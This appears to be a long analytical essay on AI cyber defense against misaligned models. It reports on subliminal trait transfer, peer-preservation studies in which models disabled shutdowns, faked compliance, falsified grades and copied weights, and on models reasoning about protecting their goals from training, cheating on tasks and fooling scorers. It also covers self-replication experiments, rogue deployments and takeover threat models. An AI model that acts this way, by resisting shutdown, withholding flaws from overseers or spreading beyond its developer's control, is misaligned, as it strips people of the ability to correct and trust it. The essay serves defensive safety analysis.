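Two copies of a model have the same learned parameters, so any aim that came from training is in both, although different instructions may bring it out in only one. A model family can also include models with different parameters that are related through their training data. For example, a developer may have trained a security tool partly on text that an older model wrote, and if the older model was misaligned, the tool might have picked up some of its misalignment.

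Several studies have examined a version of this called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept only the responses that contained nothing but numbers, trained a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of them, and asked the student about its favorite animal.

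The student often picked up the preference. In one test with wolves, both teacher and student were a small version of the open-weight model Qwen. With Qwen's standard opening instruction, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. With an instruction describing the student as ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. But the student that had reached 50.4% mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time when the researchers left out the instruction it had seen in training. Preferences for some animals didn't transfer at all, and no preference transferred in the Llama 3.1 model.

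The effect also depended on the training method. It appeared with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged, but disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. If that holds for larger models, the risk is greater for a security company that adapts someone else's model with LoRA than for a developer that trains its own from scratch.

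*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits pass from teacher to student most consistently when both come from the same model, but cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may also become more likely to express traits related to the teacher's.

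A fondness for wolves is very different from a policy of hiding security flaws, so these experiments provide little evidence about how likely such a policy is to spread. But they do show that inspecting the training text isn't always enough to rule it out.

Shared training seems more likely to matter than models learning habits from each other. Models that go through training like OpenAI's, which sometimes rewarded cheating, may all learn to cheat from those rewards.

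### Models that protect other models

A defending model might also help an attacking model without sharing its aims, simply because it is reluctant to harm another AI.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study by researchers at two University of California campuses, tested whether models protect other models without being asked. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes a scenario in which a fictional company tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI. Gemini knows about the other AI only from records of past interactions. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other AI.

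All eight models in the study sometimes protected another model anyway. They disabled shutdown procedures, put deliberate errors in their answers, pretended to comply, and copied the other model's weights elsewhere. They did this more often for a model that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%, but they also protected models they recognized as uncooperative.

In one of the scenarios, according to Fortune, models that had to grade another model's work sometimes graded honestly when they thought people were watching and falsified the scores when they thought nobody was. A security tool that withheld or softened findings to protect another model would be doing much the same thing.

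The researchers' explanations, which Fortune (2026) also reported, include that models imitate how people protect each other in the texts they learn from, and that models are generally averse to harming other agents. These explanations give little reason to expect a model to hide a flaw in a hospital's billing software, since reporting the flaw harms no AI. But both tendencies could affect how the hospital's security model responds if it is asked to help shut down an attacking model. The study is therefore better evidence about responding to an attack than about searching for flaws beforehand.

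The study also used invented scenarios and models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and its highest rate is not typical. But eight models from about six developers all showed the behavior, so choosing another developer's model would not by itself have avoided it.

### The dispute over sabotage

In 2025, people discussing Buterin's response to *AI 2027* argued about whether anyone would notice if a misaligned model tried to withhold something, though they had all kinds of defensive technology in mind, including protection against engineered diseases.

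Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that in the scenario, AI would produce all the defenses Buterin was counting on, and the best AIs would all be allied with one another. If a defense stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo similarly argued that if every superintelligence were misaligned, only they and their derivatives would be developing defenses, and they would sabotage any that threatened their plans.

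Davidson wondered whether misaligned AIs could hold back good defensive ideas without being detected. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts proposed a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment. The company could then train the AI to stop holding back, which might even remove the misalignment.

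Kokotajlo replied that a missing project proves little when people disagree about which projects matter. He compared the AI to OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best things the company could do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, it would quite possibly be doing none of them. Few people would take this as proof of bad intent, and those who did couldn't persuade enough others to act. Likewise, a misaligned AI could work on many impressive defenses and neglect only the few that would stop it.

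Finnveden thought the comparison was unfair because a company has much more power over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusts its AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trust it and a few lower-level employees are worried. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't bother to make the comparison he had suggested, and that it was unclear how much it would help. By the end, they disagreed more about whether a company would try hard to catch sabotage than about whether it would succeed if it did.

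The table applies the test that Davidson proposed to software flaws. It shows how often human experts would find at least one flaw that the model had not reported, assuming the same system with 100 flaws and a 20% chance that the experts find any given one.

| Model that finds 99 of 100 flaws | Unreported flaws | Chance that the experts find at least one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Reports everything it finds | 1 | 20% |
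| Withholds 5 flaws at random | 6 | 74% |
| Withholds 5 flaws that the experts have only a 2% chance of finding | 6 | 28% |

Davidson's test works well against a model that withholds flaws at random. Experts would find an unreported flaw in about 70% of audits of such a model, compared with 20% for an honest one. The test is much weaker against a model that can predict which flaws people will miss, because the rate would then be 28%, and it would take many audits to distinguish that from 20%. A model much better than people at finding flaws may also be good at predicting which ones they will miss.

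Results are easier to check in software than in the projects Kokotajlo had in mind. People can disagree about which research deserves funding, but a flaw that experts can exploit is certainly real. The experts may still not know why the model didn't report it, because a deliberate omission looks the same in a report as an honest misjudgment. Claude Opus 4.7 may have made such a misjudgment when it gave up early on ExploitGym targets.

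### Would separately built models cooperate?

Demski doubted that even hundreds of top AI companies would provide much protection, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. Finnveden worried that AIs might cooperate even if they had entirely separate histories.

Like Davidson, a commenter called GideonF replied that people could make a deal with one of the AIs. GideonF suggested that, of three misaligned AIs, one might prefer keeping 80% of all future resources in a deal with humanity over splitting them three ways with the other two. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought any such deal would be a sham because people couldn't enforce it or check that the AI meant to keep it, and any tools the AI gave them for checking would contain hidden traps.

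Davidson thought people had some advantages over other AIs as partners for an AI. People have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding, whereas AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust one another's promises. He compared such AIs to revolutionaries who turn on each other once they have won. An AI might also settle for a modest payment if it valued additional resources less and less, and then only a few people would have to agree to pay.

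Finnveden answered that the AIs would try to ensure that each still had bargaining power after the takeover, instead of relying on promises. He also expected that, once AIs passed some level of ability, people could no longer judge which ones were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave people in charge. Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, and that people might well not be.

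This exchange is about superintelligence and the division of the cosmos. The cybersecurity version is easier for the defender in at least two ways. First, if one model reports that another has left a flaw in a particular file, a person can check the file without knowing which model to trust. Second, the defender may not need to offer anything, because a model from another company with no stake in the attack only has to do the requested audit.

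Models inclined to withhold the same flaws also have to coordinate, either by communicating or by reasoning so similarly that they make the same choice separately. Copies of one model are well placed to do both, and OpenAI's agents took only a few days to organize themselves through an improvised message board. No models from different developers are known to have worked together in the break-ins of 2026.

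### A second model from another developer

How much a second model helps depends mostly on whether it withholds the same flaws as the first. Suppose the attacker and the defender's first model find the same 99 of the 100 flaws, but the first model withholds 5% of them from the defender, which leaves about five for the attacker. The defender then has another developer's model search the same system.

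| Second model | Attacker-only flaws left |
|---|---|
| Finds 90% and reports everything | about 0.5 |
| Finds 50% and reports everything | about 2.5 |
| Finds 90% and withholds 5% of its findings, unrelated to the first model's choices | about 0.7 |
| Finds 90% and withholds the same flaws as the first model | about 5 |

A weaker second model can help find flaws that the first model withholds. If the first model withholds flaws at random, those flaws are no harder to find than the rest, so a second model that finds half of all flaws will find about half of the withheld ones. The second model doesn't have to be perfectly honest, as long as it hides different flaws. A weaker model helps less if the first model withholds only flaws that weaker models tend to miss.

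GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a plausible candidate for a model that both attackers and defenders would use. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, and they consider the weak safeguards a serious help to criminals. They also accept that defenders can benefit. Hugging Face had already benefited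 from the previous version, GLM-5.2.

It is less clear how independent GLM-5.3 is of American models. Many people attribute the strength of Chinese models to distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article from August 2026, judges that distillation is not the major factor. But to the extent that a Chinese model is distilled from an American one, the two belong to the same family.

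Similar training may matter more than copied text. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes transcripts read at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its own later training. For example, it considered that a misaligned action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely in the future. It did this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training. A misaligned model could use the same reasoning to keep its real goals by behaving well only until training ended.

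Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" in training, where a model reasons about who is testing it and what will score well. OpenAI has also seen metagaming emerge in its own training, so elaborate that its researchers found it hard to say whether a model believed it was in a test. GLM-5.3 also has two more familiar faults, which American models have shown too. It repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some right answers by cheating.

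Demski has a point about similar methods, at least for bad habits, but two models can share a bad habit without sharing an aim. A model that cheats to score well might declare an audit finished when it had hardly started, and so might another company's model. This would hurt the defender in the same way that using a less skilled model would. Neither model would have any reason to protect the other's attack, and they would skip the same flaws only to the extent that they had the same weaknesses.

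The reasoning that Højmark and Newman found is more worrying among models of the same family than among models of different families. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. If a misaligned model successfully protected its own goals in the same way, those goals would survive into the later models that its developer built from it. A defender who upgraded to the developer's next security tool would then get a more skilled model with the same reason to withhold. A tool from a different developer might have other faults, but it probably wouldn't have that reason to withhold.

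## Motives, resources and limits of a misaligned attacker

Defenders will never fix every flaw, so the case for defense also relies on premise 5, that cost, the risk of detection and the fear of punishment limit what attackers do with the flaws that remain. These restraints developed around human attackers. The table compares how well they work on a criminal, a state and a misaligned model, and adds others that matter mainly for the model.

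| Restraint | Criminal | State | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attack | Strong, but weakening as AI gets cheaper | Weak | Only the budget its developer sets, or the machines it can take over |
| Need for profit | Strong | Weak | None |
| Arrest | Strong where police can reach | Weak | None, though the developer can shut it down or retrain it |
| Retaliation | Weak | Strong | None |
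| Scarce skilled labor | Strong, but weakening | Moderate | None, because it can run as many copies |
| Need for computing hardware | Weak | Weak | Strong, especially for large models |
| Shutdown by the AI's developer | Costs the criminal a tool | Costs the state a tool, unless it runs its own model | Strong, until copies run elsewhere |
| Conspicuous activity | Moderate | Strong when the operation has to stay secret | Depends on who is watching |

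### Cost, profit and punishment

According to Murphy and Stone, the cost of skilled labor has protected many badly defended organizations from criminals. That cost doesn't restrain a model inside its developer's network. OpenAI paid for the computing power that its agents used against Hugging Face, without knowing how they were using it. The developer still decides how many copies run and for how long, but that budget doesn't depend on whether an attack is profitable.

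Profit also helps defenders predict whom attackers will choose, since a bank is a more likely target than a village library. The victims of 2026 would have been much harder to predict. OpenAI's agents were looking for records of a test, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as a fictional target. A model may still attack an organization with nothing worth stealing. But a model that is trying to get one file has no reason to encrypt all the others and demand a ransom.

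Training can directly produce this kind of motive. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers reward models for solving problems aggressively, or more precisely for convincing people they have solved them. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

Prison deters some people from crime and physically prevents others from committing more. Shutting a model down prevents further attacks at least as well as prison does, but the threat of shutdown deters a model only if the model acts to avoid being shut down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that could make AI hard to control. It rates self-preservation "weakly plausible", its term for a property that some evidence supports but whose studies have serious weaknesses.

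A model that tries to preserve itself may behave well to avoid a shutdown, hide what it is doing, or attack early. If its developer will replace it in a few months, even a poor chance of success now may be better than any chance it will have later. The Hugging Face case gives some reason to expect hiding, since hundreds of the agents tried to fool the scorer they thought would check their work.

States that carry out cyberattacks worry less about arrest than about retaliation. A misaligned model has no territory or economy for a victim's government to threaten. If the model attacked from an American company's servers, that government might mistake the attack for a US government operation and retaliate against the United States.

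States also need their operations to achieve something specific. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that states face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. AI agents left to run a state's operation may break into the wrong company or make up the data they were supposed to steal. He therefore expects AI to make state attacks more efficient but not much more effective. A model that attacks on its own account doesn't have to deliver results to a sponsor, so this constraint mostly disappears, though the model can still fail by acting on information it has made up.

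### Hardware and shutdown

A criminal who loses an AI account can open another or work by hand. A model that loses its last computer has stopped altogether.

Inside the developer's network, a model has all the hardware it needs, but one company controls that hardware. In July, a single process probably stopped a large share of OpenAI's agents at once, and few criminal groups are that easy to stop. But a developer has to know about an attack before it can decide to shut it down, and OpenAI didn't yet know about this one. Anything the agents have stored also remains after a shutdown, and a different OpenAI model later used some of it.

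A few months earlier, METR had studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The July incident fits that description well. METR also expected robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The exercise was a weaker check than an audit because the companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it.

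Retraining has narrower effects than shutdown. It changes the copies the developer holds and the models the developer builds next, but not a copy already running on someone else's machine.

To get beyond its developer's reach, a model has to rent computers or steal access to them. Renting used to look like the main obstacle. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven frontier models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that a self-replicating model would have to master. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies use. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed such checks among the steps that models couldn't reliably complete, but a model that breaks into a computer doesn't have to pass them.

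### Tests of self-replication

Researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether models could take over a computer and set up a working AI model on it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% over a similar period. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one data-center chip, also reached 33%.

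In a separate demonstration, that Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single human instruction. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The Claude and OpenAI models, the best hackers in the study, copied Qwen's parameters rather than their own, which they could not access. The researchers had told the models to replicate, and each target had one simple flaw and no further defenses. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that a company with even medium monitoring would be much harder to attack.

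The success rates suggest how much monitoring might matter. For copies to multiply, each one must produce more than one working copy, on average, before defenders remove it. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% of runs by the third machine in a chain. At that rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to produce one successor, which gives a watchful defender many chances to notice it. It needs about three attempts at 33% and usually one at 81%. In another study, described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), an agent with ready-made tools to help it copy itself completed the full sequence about 37% of the time.

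Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested models on much cheaper hardware, including internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards, got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

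A population of such models would have no central off switch, but Zhou and Freeman expect it to take days to double. If it doubled every three days and nobody intervened, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two. To shrink it, defenders would have to remove more than half of the copies in every doubling period and keep cleaned devices from being reinfected. Three days gives a security team a lot of time to respond, but many owners of infected TV boxes won't have a security team and may not think of the box as a computer.

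Some agents can spread without carrying a model. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents, such as those built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, that consist of a few text files and run on someone else's model. They are much easier to copy than model parameters, but they depend on outside services, so a provider that recognizes them can cut them off.

In October, Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication as only "speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. That evidence covered models up to mid-2025, before nearly all of the improvement that Air and colleagues measured. Uuk and colleagues also warn that tests in artificial settings may not predict what happens in real ones, and this applies to the newer studies too. They doubt that anyone can fix this problem responsibly for the most dangerous abilities, since a realistic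 test of a self-spreading model would mean releasing one.

For now, hardware limits the strongest models most. An escaped frontier model needs expensive machines, whose owners may notice that someone else is using them. A model small enough to run on household devices is a much weaker hacker. Hardware becomes less of a limit as small models improve, because a model running on a TV box only has to be good enough to break into a defender's old software, however much better frontier models have become.

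### How easy it is to notice an AI attacker

Maschmeyer thinks AI attackers will often give themselves away. OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in four days, roughly three a minute. He argues that AI is poor at creativity and deception, which attack depends on, and good at detecting patterns, which defense depends on. He concludes that AI will help attackers while defenders are slow to adopt it, and then favor defense.

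His main example is weaker than he suggests. Hugging Face detected the intruders only the following week, not almost instantly as he writes, and two of the companies that Claude broke into had noticed nothing. A noisy attacker is easy to catch only if the victim is monitoring its systems, and organizations that are slow to patch are probably slow to read their logs too.

AI agents may also be noisy because they haven't learned to be quiet. OpenAI's agents had little to lose if Hugging Face noticed them. A model that expected to be shut down after an alarm would have a reason to work more slowly. That would help defenders even if they never caught it, because speed is part of what makes AI attackers so hard to handle.

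### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even a model that keeps itself running outside its developer's control would start with far fewer computers and far less money than the rest of the world. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers when people's larger share of resources would be enough to keep them in charge. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. Influence here means flexible influence, which, like money, is useful for many different goals.

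The name comes from game theory. In a game like tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

If an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the other 99%, the people could divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could do whatever the AI does. All 100 parties would then have the same prospects, so the people should expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. They could do even better by working together to shut the AI down.

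The example requires that people have aligned AI about as capable as their opponent. Without it, the hostile AI would be better at thinking, and people could not gain that advantage by imitating it. In the discussion of Christiano's article, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, suggested that the assumption was really a goal to work toward. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for the sake of argument, but agreed that the goal deserved a better name.

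The assumption is harder to defend for cyberattacks, because an attacker can take resources from others instead of earning its own. Suppose there are 100 units of computing power, of which the AI has one and 99 groups have the rest. If the AI breaks into the groups' systems and takes over a tenth of their computers, it gains 9.9 units and holds almost 11% of the total. The groups could restore the original shares by doing the same to the AI and to one another, since each would then gain as much as it lost. But a sensible hospital won't break into its neighbors' servers to keep up with a rogue AI, and copying the attack would wreck the networks people depend on even if it preserved their share of computing power.

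Defenders can sensibly copy the attacker's search for flaws. If they search their own systems as skillfully as the attacker does and fix the flaws they find, they benefit from the attacker's method without attacking anyone. For this part of the problem, the strategy-stealing assumption amounts to premises 2 to 4 of the case for defense.

Defenders also have to know what to copy. A hostile AI with 1% of the world's resources might hide until it could disable everyone else with one attack, and people can't copy this strategy if they don't know the AI exists. If the attack also destroys its opponents' resources, the AI's share rises even though it has gained nothing, and nobody is left who is able to copy it.

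Wei Dai raised a related objection, that people may be unable to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they don't understand it. An aligned AI that defers to its users' wishes would inherit their mistakes. Christiano answered that users wouldn't have to choose the strategy themselves. They could ask an AI to gain flexible influence for them and keep them in control of it, and the AI would know as well as an unaligned one which resources are worth having. Wei Dai still objected that Christiano was describing an AI that follows narrow wishes when he argued that it was safe, but one that follows very broad wishes when he argued that it was competitive.

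Wei Dai's objection is less serious for software flaws than in general, because an engineer can confirm that an exploit works, and that a patch stops it, without understanding how an AI found the flaw. The objection is more serious for a long campaign of innocent-looking steps, because a defender who doesn't understand the plan may not see anything to fix.

### Attackers that break the law

A related argument is that defensive AI has to obey the law, while a hostile AI can ignore it. A company's security agent can search the company's own systems and remove an intruder. But it can't delete the intruder from someone else's server, because the company would be liable. The hostile AI can spread to any machine it can break into, spend money from hacked accounts, and pay people to help it without telling them the truth.

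Criminals have always had this freedom to ignore the law, but they risk prison when they use it, which helps defenders. A misaligned model can break the law without that risk.

Lawful defenders can get support that a model in hiding can't ask for under its own name. They can raise money openly, hire thousands of people, warn the public and be believed, and ask the police or a cloud provider for help. Hugging Face told the public within days what had happened. The early access programs that gave defenders Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber also depend on companies and governments trusting each other enough to sign contracts.

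These advantages are large where a few competent organizations own the machines. A data center's owner, for example, can give permission to remove an intruder. The advantages are smaller against a model that has spread across household devices, because defenders would need permission from a great many owners in many countries, or would have to persuade a court in each country to let the police act without it. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but an AI that may enter anyone's computer is itself dangerous, especially if it belongs to the same model family as the attacker.

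### Average losses and the worst case

People usually judge cyber defense by its average results. If a criminal attacks 1,000 organizations, gets into 1% of them and costs each victim $200,000, the average loss is $2,000. Insurance can cover that, and the criminal will stop if he spends more on the attacks than he earns from the ten victims, so defense is doing well by these measures.

A misaligned model might need only one success, such as placing a copy of itself where its developer can't reach it. If it makes the same 1,000 attempts, each with the same independent 1% chance of success, it has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once. To get that chance below 10%, defenders would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 9,500. Defenses that are good enough against criminals could therefore be nearly useless against the model.

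This calculation gives the model 1,000 attempts whatever happens. In practice, defenders may catch it along the way. Let s be the chance that a given attempt succeeds and c the chance that the attempt leads defenders to catch the model and stop it for good. If neither happens, the model tries again. The chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is then

s / (s + c)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that an attempt gets the model stopped | Chance that it succeeds first |
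|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

If defenders become ten times as likely to detect failed attempts, the model's chance of eventually succeeding falls exactly as much as if its attempts succeeded a tenth as often. Shutdown therefore matters a great deal, even if it deters nobody. One alarm can lead the developer to shut down every copy on its network, whereas arresting one criminal leaves all the others at work. But shutdown stops the model for good only while all the copies are within reach. Once some run elsewhere, the chance that a failed attempt leads to the model being stopped for good falls towards zero, and it can keep trying.

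### Is one breach enough?

Some people who worry about AI takeover argue more broadly that a hostile AI could attack through computer networks, biological weapons, the manipulation of people, or several other domains. If it can win in one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, they say, strong defenses in the others are worthless. If the defenses in five domains each have a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 95%. If one drops to 50%, the overall chance falls to 48%, and perfecting the other four would raise it only to 50%.

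The usual reply to the single-domain argument is that defenses come in layers. Layers help when an attacker has to pass all of them: if three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through. The single-domain argument applies when a route avoids most of the layers.

The argument assumes that victory in one domain is sufficient. Its logic is hard to fault, but that assumption is doubtful for cyberattack. A breach can give an AI secrets, money, computing power and control over machines, but people can respond by disconnecting those machines, restoring them from backups or doing without them for a time. In one hypothetical route to takeover, an AI escapes from its developer, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon once and threatens to fire it again. Even this short plan needs persuasion and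 a badly designed weapons system as well as hacking, and defenders could interrupt it at any of those points.

Uuk and colleagues cite a distinction by Stix and others between "bounded" loss of control, which does severe harm but which people can end, and "strict" loss of control, which is both severe and very hard to end. A cyberattack on its own could plausibly cause the bounded kind, for instance by shutting down hospitals and power grids in several countries at once. No one could have foreseen harm on that scale from average losses from crime. To make the loss of control strict, the attacker would also have to keep people from repairing the damage. That may require physical power, which Davidson points out takes years to build.

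The single-domain argument is most convincing when the target is an AI developer. A misaligned model that controlled the company's training systems could influence the aims of its next models, including those used in security tools that other organizations would later rely on. People who restored their networks with those tools would spread the misalignment. OpenAI's agents took over a machine in the company's research network in July, but that is far short of controlling a training run.

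## Which defenses still work against a misaligned model

An organization can't choose who attacks it, so the most useful defenses work against several kinds of attacker. Three of the attackers described earlier cover most of the range: a criminal with a public model, a state running a stolen model, and a misaligned model its developer has not released.

### Safeguards and account bans

Safeguards work best against criminals, because a provider can refuse their requests and close their accounts. Anthropic has also added probes, which measure activity inside the model as it writes to detect signs of a harmful response. SC Media reports that the company was considering blocking suspicious traffic in real time and expected this to interfere with some defensive work.

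A criminal blocked by a model's safeguards can switch to an open-weight model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't update the safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded, and that cheap retraining weakens its refusals. A state that steals a model can retrain it too, so safeguards offer almost no protection against such a state. Safeguards can also fail on a provider's own service when an attack consists of many steps that each look harmless.

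Closing accounts can't stop a misaligned model that has none, but safeguards would restrict it if its developer left them on. OpenAI offers its customers a safeguard in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face attack, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. A developer measuring how well a model hacks has good reason to turn off its refusals but little reason to turn off the reviewer, since the test only requires the model to attack its assigned target.

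### AI-written patches

No attacker, however skilled, can use a flaw that a patch has removed. The three attackers differ in what they can do with the flaws that remain. The state's stolen model may find some that the defender's weaker model missed. The misaligned model may get help from the model that writes the patches, if the two are related.

A patch is also new code that people willingly install on thousands of machines, so a misaligned model that writes patches could use one to add a flaw. Engineers usually test a patch by trying the original exploit again, but its failure shows only that one way in is closed. PHP's maintainers had to issue another fix in November because the PHP2Shell patch was incomplete, though nobody has suggested this was deliberate. Engineers can read a short patch closely, but AI now produces patches by the hundred.

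### From trusting a model to trusting a checker

Formal verification can show that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whoever wrote the program. It has four parts:

- The specification states the property exactly, for example that the program never writes outside its own memory.
- The machine model describes mathematically what each processor instruction does.
- The proof shows, step by step, that the program has the property on that machine.
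- The checker is a small program that tests whether each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

Finding a proof can take years of skilled work, but checking one is mechanical, so an AI can write the proof without anyone having to trust it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The checker will also reject an invalid proof from a model that is trying to deceive people.

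Defenders still have to trust the specification, the machine model and the checker, but these can be far smaller than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine model. People guided an agent in writing the specification, and the checker accepted a proof only if it matched the specification they had approved. The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

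Requiring proofs also makes it easier to notice when a model withholds something. If a model searches a program for flaws and reports none, the model's owner can't tell whether it found none or didn't report what it found. If the model must instead prove that the program is safe and withholds the proof, the owner knows not to rely on the program. The owner may still not know whether the proof is missing because the program has a flaw, because the proof was too hard, or because the model wasn't trying.

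### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest test of this approach so far. Over a few weeks, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, and a computer testing a million per second would need 38 billion years to try them all. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into specifications that cover every input up to a size limit. Claude then wrote the proofs in the Rocq language, and Rocq's checker accepted them.

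EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that 239 test programs built from these libraries exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Attackers can often use memory errors to take control of a program.

The proofs leave out a good deal:

- Mistakes that don't cause a crash or a memory error. A library could still accept a forged signature, for instance.
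- Parts of a library that the 239 test programs never use.
- Programs that run several threads at once or load other code when they start, and hardware that misbehaves.
- The versions most people run. The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers.
- The original code of libraries that Claude had to repair first. Users of those libraries are still exposed until they install the repaired version.

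Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, along with many of the successful proofs, so that outsiders can check the work.

The bug fixes may have helped defenders as much as the proofs did. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion. Either is too much for anyone to read, so the method is useful only if the proof checker is sound.

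A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported progress on the processor problem with a proof about a complete program running on x86. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler that turned human-readable code into machine instructions.

Most software is still far from this standard. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the main program that runs Python code into the proof language Lean. With 16% of it finished, they had found about 55 bugs that could crash the program or corrupt its memory. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor suggests verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines first. Even a fully verified program will let in an intruder with a stolen password.

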